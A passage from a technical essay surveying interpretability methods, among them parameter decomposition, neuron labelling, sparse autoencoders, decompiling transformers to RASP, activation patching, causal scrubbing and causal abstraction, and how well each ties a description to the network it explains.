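One way around the problem is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark where it would have written a double one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code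 should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The approach also requires verifying that the two models match to within a known tolerance.

### Splitting the weights into a sum

Parameter decomposition divides a trained network's weights into overlapping parts, without assuming that a module is a group of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, by comparison, to look for meaningful directions in the activations, which are the inputs and results of the computation that the weights carry out.

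A small example shows how weights can overlap. Suppose that one step of a network turns two inputs into two outputs:

- y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
- y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Dividing the four weights among separate modules would not simplify this, but the step can also be written as the sum of two parts. One part computes 1.5(x₁ + x₂) and adds it to both outputs. The other computes 0.5(x₁ − x₂), adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. The second part is zero when the two inputs are equal, and the first is zero when they are opposite, so in those cases only the other part is needed to explain the result. Each of the four weights belongs partly to both parts.

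Each of these parts is a rank-one matrix, which computes a single number from its inputs and writes a multiple of that number to each output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that searches for such parts in a language model. VPD builds on two methods from 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which their inventors had tested mainly on toy models.

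VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where vᵢ determines what part i reads, uᵢ determines what it writes, and Δ is whatever the parts fail to reproduce. Training adjusts the parts to meet four conditions:

1. They add up to the original weights. Including Δ makes this exactly true, and a penalty keeps Δ small.
2. They are simple. Each part has rank one, and a further penalty discourages parts that are needed on many inputs.
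3. Few of them are needed at a time. A second neural network, trained alongside, gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text.
4. The parts with no importance don't matter. It should be possible to turn them down by any amount, in any combination, without much change in the model's output.

The fourth condition excludes some empty explanations. Without it, one could invent a separate part for every training example, fit that part to reproduce the model's output on that example alone, and declare all the other parts unimportant for that example. The result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. One could also easily overlook two parts that cancel each other out, since removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

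Nobody can check every combination of parts, so Stochastic Parameter Decomposition turned parts down by random amounts. VPD also searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains the parts to withstand them. If this succeeds, explanations of different inputs can be combined, so the parts needed for one sentence, together with those needed for another, should still give the right output on both.

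Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the table that converts between tokens and numbers, which holds more than half of the parameters, and decomposed the other 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. The next table shows how well the model predicted text without Δ. The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of training.

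| What was left running | Loss | Share of the original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| All the parts, with unneeded ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The weights missing from the parts therefore make little difference on average. Dropping the parts that VPD marks as unneeded hurts performance more, leaving a model no better than the original was after 12% of its training.

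The adversarial search exposes a more serious weakness, which is that turning down only parts marked as unneeded can drastically change the model's output. The researchers measured the change using the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, which is zero when they agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 steps, and 40.2 after 320.

So the claim that "only these 205 parts matter here" does not yet have a worst-case guarantee. The original model wouldn't necessarily misbehave, because nobody turns down its parts when it runs. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can add up tiny effects from many unused parts, which a good explanation might reasonably ignore. But they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

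Many of the parts seem to have recognisable jobs. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* traces how the model predicts "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One path carries the information that the princess is female, and another responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. Some jobs involve several attention heads, so dividing the network into heads would have split them. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single part by hand so that the model completed emoticons with an "o", as in a shocked face. The edit had some side effects, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better result. They say they picked this example because only a few parts seemed to deal with emoticons.

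Each part has a simple interface, since it reads one number, but parts that feed the same neuron interact. If one contributes 1 and another contributes −1, a ReLU neuron receives 0 and outputs 0. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately would give 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The contributions add up exactly in the neuron's input but not in its output, so a proof about one part needs to take account of the others. An early investigation suggests that these interactions may be simpler than they could have been, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this far from definitive. Their diagrams show which parts influence which others but not how, so nobody can compute the model's output from the diagrams alone.

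Another difficulty is that the network that assigns the importances is itself a trained transformer that nobody has explained, whereas Filan's proposal required trusted algorithms for extracting a description. In principle, a verifier could check the network's output on a particular input by testing whether the parts marked as unimportant have no effect. A claim about a whole domain would need this check to pass on every input, and it would fail wherever the network wrongly marked a part as unimportant.

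### Splitting classifiers into reusable parts

Software engineers have divided networks for a different reason, which is to reuse or replace part of a trained model without training a new one, as programmers do with ordinary modules. Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan began this line of work in 2020. The usual approach is to cut a classifier into one module for each class, so a digit classifier becomes ten modules, each of which detects a single digit.

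*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) reports tests on nine combinations of datasets and image classifiers. The researchers split each network into modules and put them back together, and in every case the reassembled network performed worse than the original. They also wanted each module to share as little as possible with the original network, since a module that kept everything would just be a copy. They then combined modules for two classes, sometimes from different datasets, into new classifiers and compared these with networks trained from scratch.

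*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and reports very little loss of performance. One model, which translated English into three languages, yielded three modules. Developers could combine any two of these modules, but could not use them with networks that take in or produce a different kind of sequence.

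These modules have the clearest interfaces, because each takes the same input as the original classifier and makes one decision, such as whether a picture shows a 3. A verifier could treat such a module as a small network and check its robustness, for example. This division leaves unexplained nearly everything inside each module, as well as the difference between the reassembled modules and the original, which a test score measures only on average. Isolating the part of a network that recognises a 3 does not reveal how it does so, and a specification for "this picture shows a 3" is no easier to write than one for "this picture shows a pedestrian".

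## Describing what a module computes

After choosing a module, someone has to state what it computes, in words, as a program or as a formula. In words, the module in the self-driving car "passes on the stronger of two warnings". As a program, it is "if a is larger than b, return a; otherwise return b", and as a formula it is max(a, b). For readings of 0.3 and 0.7, the program and the formula both give 0.7, which anyone can compare with the module's output of 0.693. The words don't give a number, so whether 0.693 agrees with them is a matter of interpretation.

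### Labels in words

Most descriptions of parts of language models are in words, largely because another language model can write them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported labels that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the procedure in three steps.

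1. GPT-4 receives pieces of text together with the neuron's activations and writes a short label, such as "days of the week".
2. Using the label, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a label's predictions fall within a given tolerance of the neuron's activations, because predictions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with activations of 10, 20 and 30. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and the method did worse on larger models.

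In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter test to 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the label and on nothing else.

- False positives: something fits the label but the neuron doesn't fire. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences.
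- False negatives: the neuron fires on something that doesn't fit the label. The same neuron fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Here the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted.

On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. Among these neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with a more accurate label.

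The original scores missed these errors because each was based on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The five strongest texts all contain "2000", and if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

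The labels also describe only what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. When Huang, Geiger and colleagues changed the neurons' activations directly, they found little evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels suggested.

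### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often have several unrelated functions, so researchers now also label features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the network being studied. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a common version. An encoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of feature values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then approximates the original activations from the values that remain.

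In the layer that stored three features in two numbers, suppose that the encoder and decoder both use the directions A, B and C, the encoder sets negative values to zero, and k is 2. If only A is present, the decoder rebuilds the layer's numbers exactly. If A and B are both present, the encoder again reads only 0.5 for each, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), half of what it should. A description in terms of these features misses the other half, which belongs to the unexplained part. In a real model, researchers can measure how much such errors affect the predictions by feeding the rebuilt numbers into the remaining layers and comparing the results with the original predictions.

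Making the autoencoder larger improves reconstruction, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists problems that come with size. In feature splitting, one feature splits into several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a narrow feature fires in place of a general one, so the general feature doesn't fire in some cases where its label implies that it should. This is the same kind of false positive as in the "Thursday" case.

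The basic labeling procedure has changed little since 2023, but the tests are harder. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses two tests besides predicting activations. In detection, a language model uses the label to classify texts by whether they contain the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

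*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detection test that avoids several of the earlier weaknesses. One model writes the labels and another tests them on different articles. The test includes texts on which the feature fires weakly, and up to 50 harder negatives, which are texts where a similar feature fires but this one doesn't. For a "days of the week" feature, a harder negative might be a sentence about months. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a less strict test. A single model writes a label of up to 20 words from 10 documents, then uses the label to sort 50 documents by how strongly the feature fires. It doesn't have to find the words responsible.

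According to the full title of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, choices about the procedure account for most of the variation in scores between studies, so the scores are hard to compare. A good score may also be weak evidence about the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis and recommends controls, including randomised autoencoders and randomised models. If features from a randomised model get equally good labels, the labels are not evidence of anything the model learned.

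The words in a label remain vague even when the tests improve. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out that readers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Every test above uses another language model to resolve such questions, so the label's exact meaning depends on a network that nobody has verified. The tests produce estimates from samples, usually of whether a feature fires rather than of its value.

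### Programs for transformers

A program has a definite output for every input, so researchers can compare its outputs directly with a network's. For transformers, they often use RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` records which positions each position should read from, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Together, they act like an attention head.

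Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

- `flip = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)`
- `reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

In "hey", the positions are 0, 1 and 2. Position 0 reads from position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which holds "y". Position 1 reads from itself and position 2 reads from position 0, so the result is "yeh". When a position selects several others, it receives their average. If the three positions hold 1, 2 and 3, and each reads from all earlier positions, the last one receives the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

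*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from the weights is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) attempt this for small transformers trained in the ordinary way, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their three-stage method uses D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP, which takes weighted averages as real attention heads do.

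1. Rewrite the whole transformer as a program. The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Information can travel from these to the output by many paths, through different heads and layers, and each path gets its own variable. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines. Four compare tokens and positions with each other, two do the averaging, one stands for the MLP, five turn variables into scores for the next token, and the last adds up the scores.
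2. Search for a small part of the program that is sufficient. An automatic search replaces pieces of the program with constants, balancing the number of pieces it keeps against the change in the model's predictions.
3. Simplify what remains. Where possible, the method swaps a table of weights for a ready-made operation, such as "read from the previous position". Where nothing in the library fits, a person has to interpret the table.

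A theorem guarantees that the program from the rewriting stage computes exactly the same function as the transformer, provided that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each list of numbers according to how spread out they are, and in practice the replacement is approximate. No theorem covers the later stages, so the researchers test the resulting program on random inputs. They count it as successful if it makes the same predictions as the model, at every position that matters, on at least 90% of the inputs.

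The models had up to four layers. They were trained on sequences of at most 50 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting a list, copying a string or finding the most frequent symbol. Others used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, and the model had to give every symbol that could come next.

| Tasks | Does the best model work on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Programs recovered |
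|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The successful programs can be very short. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the rewriting stage would produce 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model, though the method never writes out the longer version in full. Both shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and output the symbol with the highest score.

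Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the marker that begins every string. In OpenAI's bracket circuit, a signal for open brackets faded as the list grew longer. This program avoids that problem because the shares of an unmatched bracket and the single start marker shrink at the same rate as the string grows.

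Huang, Bakalova and colleagues connect their results to a conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. Models that fail on longer inputs may be using a mix of rules that can't be written as a short program. One partly trained model correctly copied 99.9% of strings of up to 50 tokens and 81% of those with more than 100, but the method could not recover a program from it. The method did recover one after further training raised the model's accuracy on the longest strings to about 99%.

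The failing models may be simple on short inputs and messy only on long ones. To test this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest ones, and tried to match their behaviour on short inputs alone. They could then decompile three of the six.

Generalising and having a short program don't always go together either. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten copies of a model from different random starting weights. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs, and the programs were not all the same. On a task with three interleaved strings, two models yielded programs even though none of the ten generalised.

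This pattern is a problem for safety checks, because the method usually returns nothing for models that behave well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, and those are the models developers most need to understand. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about transformers. They also think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

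### Programs recovered by other methods

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained one transformer to read the weights of another and write out its RASP program. They generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained the decompiler on the pairs of weights and programs. On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced just over 30% exactly when it was given the correct program so far at each step and had to supply only the next piece. When it had to write the whole program, it got 26% exactly right, but 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals.

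One of these equivalent programs used the absolute value of x where the original used "x if x is positive, otherwise 0". The two differ only when x is negative, and x came from an earlier step that never outputs negative numbers. So whether the recovered program is correct depends on the domain, as with any other description.

These results provide little evidence about ordinary networks, because compiled weights are sparse and orderly while trained weights are dense. The decompiler was also about 1,000 times larger than the networks it could decompile, and nobody had explained how it worked. Even the 5 to 12 line programs it recovered could take a person some minutes to understand.

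*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for recovering Python programs from recurrent networks. These networks carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step of a sequence to the next. MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in testing and simplifies its weights. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into separate clusters. If they do, it can replace the states with whole numbers or bits and describe the network with lookup tables. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

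For example, suppose a hidden state is a single number that takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can store the integer k instead of the decimal value. In a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the digit to output and the carry, as in addition by hand.

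MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. But GPT-4 Turbo had to guess each program from examples, without a network to describe, so the comparison tests writing programs rather than explaining networks. MIPS failed when the clusters were too noisy or when the network stored information in continuously varying numbers. Both problems seem likely to be worse in large networks. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first attempt.

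The program for binary addition was also proved correct for any binary numbers, using the verification tool Dafny. The proof shows that the program, which serves as the description of the network, meets a specification. It does not show that the network matches the program for every input, since that match had only been tested.

### When a formula is available

A formula is the easiest description to check, because it can go straight into the condition |m(x) − d(x)| ≤ ε. A useful one is available mainly in these cases:

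- The module's inputs take only a few values, so that someone can list every case. MIPS can always write a formula for a table of bits by joining the combinations that give 1 with "or". Two bits have four combinations, but 30 bits have over a billion.
- The module is linear, or is made of a few linear pieces, as max(a, b) is.
- The task has a known mathematical structure, as modular addition does.

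In principle, every ReLU network has an exact formula, because the output is a linear function of the inputs for any given set of active neurons. But 20 neurons can have up to about a million on/off patterns, and a formula with a million cases explains little more than the weights do.

### Comparison with verified decompilation

Decompilers for ordinary software show how a description could be linked more strongly to the original. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) recovers C programs from assembly code (low-level processor instructions) produced by CompCert, a verified C compiler. Whenever it returns a program, a machine-checked theorem guarantees that the assembly code can match every well-defined behaviour of that program. If the C program can never perform an undefined operation, the two have the same observable behaviour.

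The theorem holds even if the search for a program is unreliable. Unverified tools propose candidates, and validators, which the researchers have proved correct, accept or reject them. One validator runs a stage of CompCert on the candidate and accepts it only if the output is identical to the supplied assembly code. If no candidate passes, DeCompCert returns no certified program.

The researchers tested it on code compiled from about 2.16 million lines of C. When they supplied the number and types of each function's inputs and outputs, it recovered all 3,173 eligible cases. Without this information, it recovered 2,606 of 3,164, or 82.4%.

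No neural method described here offers an equivalent guarantee for its final output.

| Method | What connects the description to the original |
|---|---|
| Labels in words | Another model's predictions on sampled texts |
| D-RASP | A theorem for the rewriting stage, if layer normalisation is replaceable, then at least 90% agreement on random inputs |
| MIPS | Perfect accuracy on test examples |
| Decompiling Tracr models | Comparison with the known source program |
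| DeCompCert | A theorem covering every well-defined behaviour of the recovered program |

This is difficult partly because a trained transformer, unlike CompCert's output, never had source code, and compiling a recovered program would not reproduce the transformer's weights. Tracr models are an exception, since one could recompile the recovered program and compare the weights, much as DeCompCert does.

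For trained networks, a validator would have to prove that the description's outputs match the module's to within a tolerance. If that were possible, the program that proposed the description could be as opaque as Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, and only the validator would have to meet Filan's requirement for trusted algorithms. Labels in words are too vague for such a proof. A D-RASP program is precise enough, but checking every case is infeasible because there are more than 10⁴⁵ binary strings of length 150.

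## Testing a description by intervening on the network

A program that gives the same answers as a transformer may reach them by different steps. This matters for Filan's proposal because searching a description for a subroutine that deceives people makes sense only if the network carries out the steps described. To test whether it does, researchers change activations inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

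### Patching

The basic technique is patching, which means replacing some internal activations with other values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it using a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations of one component, such as an attention head. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing the component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

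The replacement can also be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a randomly drawn input (resampling). These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

- Zero: suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later neurons may rely on the 5 as a constant, so setting it to zero changes the output. The average and every resampled value are also 5, so they change nothing.
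- Mean: suppose a neuron outputs 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next step uses only the absolute value, which is always 1. The average is 0, an activation that this neuron never has, and patching it in changes the next step's result to 0. Resampling gives 1 or −1 and changes nothing.
- Resampling: each value is one that the neuron really takes, but the combination with other neurons may be new. If two neurons always have equal activations and a later step subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0 until someone resamples only one of them.

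A component can also be important even if intervening on it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables the component that usually performs the function. And even a strong effect doesn't show what a component does. The Eiffel Tower patch would work just as well on a component that only identifies the landmark, with later layers retrieving its location.

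### Swaps that should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* shows how to turn a whole description into resampling tests. A description implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so researchers can swap them and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

For example, suppose a network receives four numbers and answers "yes" if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. The answer is "yes" for (3, 3, 8, 8) and (1, 2, 5, 8), and "no" for (3, 3, 5, 8). Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a similar task with lists of numbers in place of single ones. Suppose also that the network computes the distance between the two numbers in each pair, and that a researcher describes it as follows:

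1. Check whether the left pair is equal.
2. Check whether the right pair is equal.
3. Answer "yes" if the two results are the same.

According to this description, the left distance affects the answer only through whether it is zero. The researcher can run the network on (1, 2, 5, 8), where the left distance is 1, and replace that distance with 8, its value for (1, 9, 4, 4). The left pair is unequal in both inputs, so the answer should still be "yes". If the answer changes, the later layers must be using the size of the distance, and the description is wrong. The researcher should also be able to replace anything the description leaves out with its value on any other input without changing the answer.

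Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues intend the method as a quantitative evaluation (*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*). One possible score is the percentage of loss recovered. If the model's loss is 0.2, the loss with randomly shuffled outputs is 0.7, and the loss after all the permitted swaps is 0.3, the description recovers (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 80%. The score is based on average loss, so rare behaviour hardly affects it.

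A description can also pass the test because it rules out very little. "Output = f2(f1(input))" only splits the network in half, so every activation may still depend on the whole input. This description permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss.

### Swaps that should matter

Causal abstraction also tests swaps that should change the answer. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the described algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

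In the network with four inputs, the researcher might take the left distance from one run and put it into another:

| Run | Left distance | Right distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 8) | 0 | 3 | No |
| (1, 2, 4, 4) | 1 | 0 | No |
| (3, 3, 5, 8), with the left distance from (1, 2, 4, 4) | 1 | 3 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap changes the result for the left pair from "equal" to "unequal". The right pair is also unequal, so the algorithm outputs "yes", and so does the network. Neither input produces "yes" without the swap, so the network couldn't have passed the test by copying the output of the other run.

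The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers normally estimate it from sampled inputs.

The test requires knowing where the network stores each intermediate value. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges, researchers who test the wrong places may miss a structure that exists. A method called distributed alignment search therefore trains an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps the coordinates that should hold the intermediate value, then converts the result back into ordinary activations. In the original method, the map is a rotation, a linear map in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

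### Axioms for a valid description

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object that causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, as usually applied, compare final outputs and don't directly check intermediate results. They propose four axioms that cover both outputs and intermediate results.

The network consists of a series of components, and the description has the same number of steps. A function αᵢ translates the network's activations after component i into the terms of the description, such as "the left pair is equal", and γᵢ translates in the other direction. Let aᵢ be the network's activations after component i, dᵢ step i of the description, and sᵢ the result of running the description from the input up to step i. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution:

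1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ. The description, run from the start, reaches the same intermediate result as the network.
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(aᵢ) = dᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)). A single step of the description gives the right result when it starts from the network's own previous activations.
3. Prefix replaceability: the final output stays the same if the rest of the network continues from γᵢ(sᵢ), so that the description replaces everything up to component i.
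4. Component replaceability: the final output stays the same if the description replaces only component i.

Checking the steps one at a time is not enough, because errors can build up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, every step passes with ε = 0.05, but the description as a whole might be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that it can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joined two variables, or their negations, with "or". For example, the shorter formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because both clauses are true when x₀ is true and the other variables are false. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

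The model's attention patterns suggested that the first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, the model combines information about both variables, so this position represents the whole clause. The second layer then tests truth assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a small network can check them all. Of the 512 neurons in this layer's MLP, 34 have a noticeable effect on the answer. Each responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and a strong response from any of them makes the model answer "satisfiable".

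The researchers described these 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron is on if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other version uses decision trees, which also account for assignments that make a neuron less active. The table shows the 95% confidence upper limits on ε when the description runs from the start of the formula.

| Steps covered by the description | Intermediate result is wrong | Replacing the network's own steps changes the answer |
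|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Parsing and trying assignments, with decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Parsing and trying assignments, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The description of the parser matched the network on every test formula when the order of the two variables in a clause was ignored. When order counts, the limit on the mismatch rate rises to 84.9%. Replacing the parser still changed some answers, partly because the researchers replaced activations outside the clause positions with averages.

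The simple version describes the neurons less accurately, but replacing the neurons with it changes fewer of the model's answers. Anyone who compared only final outputs would therefore prefer the less accurate description.

The result also depends on γ, the translation back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.5, but γ gave every such neuron an activation of 2. Without this boost, the limits on changed answers rose from 1.3% to 24.9% for the decision trees and from 0.3% to 13.5% for the simple version. They found that a reliable interpretation needed the boost, so some of the agreement comes from the translation.

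The researchers also tested an existing description of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The description, which uses sines and cosines, passed on every test input when they treated intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared intermediate values rounded to one decimal place, ε for the second component rose to 1, the worst possible value. As with tolerance, whether the description is correct depends on which differences between intermediate states count.

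### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Patching a whole component can change several features at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activations. If v is a unit vector in that direction, the activations h become h + (p′ − p)v, where p and p′ are the scalar projections of the original and replacement activations onto v.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network that returns its input. The network turns x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ passes x to the output, since h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero.

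Suppose that x is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where x is 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has turned a difference between the two runs in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in h₂, which is normally inactive. As a result, the direction wrongly appears to store the input. Patching h₁ or h₂ separately leaves the output at 1.

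Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The model had to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, so the right name is "Mary". According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about which name came first, and heads in later layers use it to predict the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

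The researchers nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in this MLP that stores the order of the names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a 100% reduction means that no preference remained on average. Patching the direction they found reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

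The same method also found a good direction in the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model now tended to favour the wrong name. Most of the effect remained after a similar check.

Misleading directions may be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in any MLP that sits between two components when one passes a feature to the other. They concede that the distinction between misleading and real directions is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the coordinates turns one into the other. But in GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components.

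Dormancy is also hard to establish by sampling, which matters for safety. In the toy network, h₂ is zero for every possible input, but in a language model "dormant" usually means only that swaps between ordinary inputs have little effect. An unusual input might still activate the pathway.

### Incompatible descriptions that pass the same tests

More than one description may pass even a test without such false positives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list large numbers of possible explanations and test them all. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

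The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

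The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has made a similar count for a large language model, and the researchers accept that the problem might not appear there in the same form.

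Having many explanations may do no harm for claims about outputs, because any description that is faithful throughout the domain can support a proof that the output meets a specification. But a claim that the network has no subroutine for deception requires the right description, because a step that appears in one description may be missing from another.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

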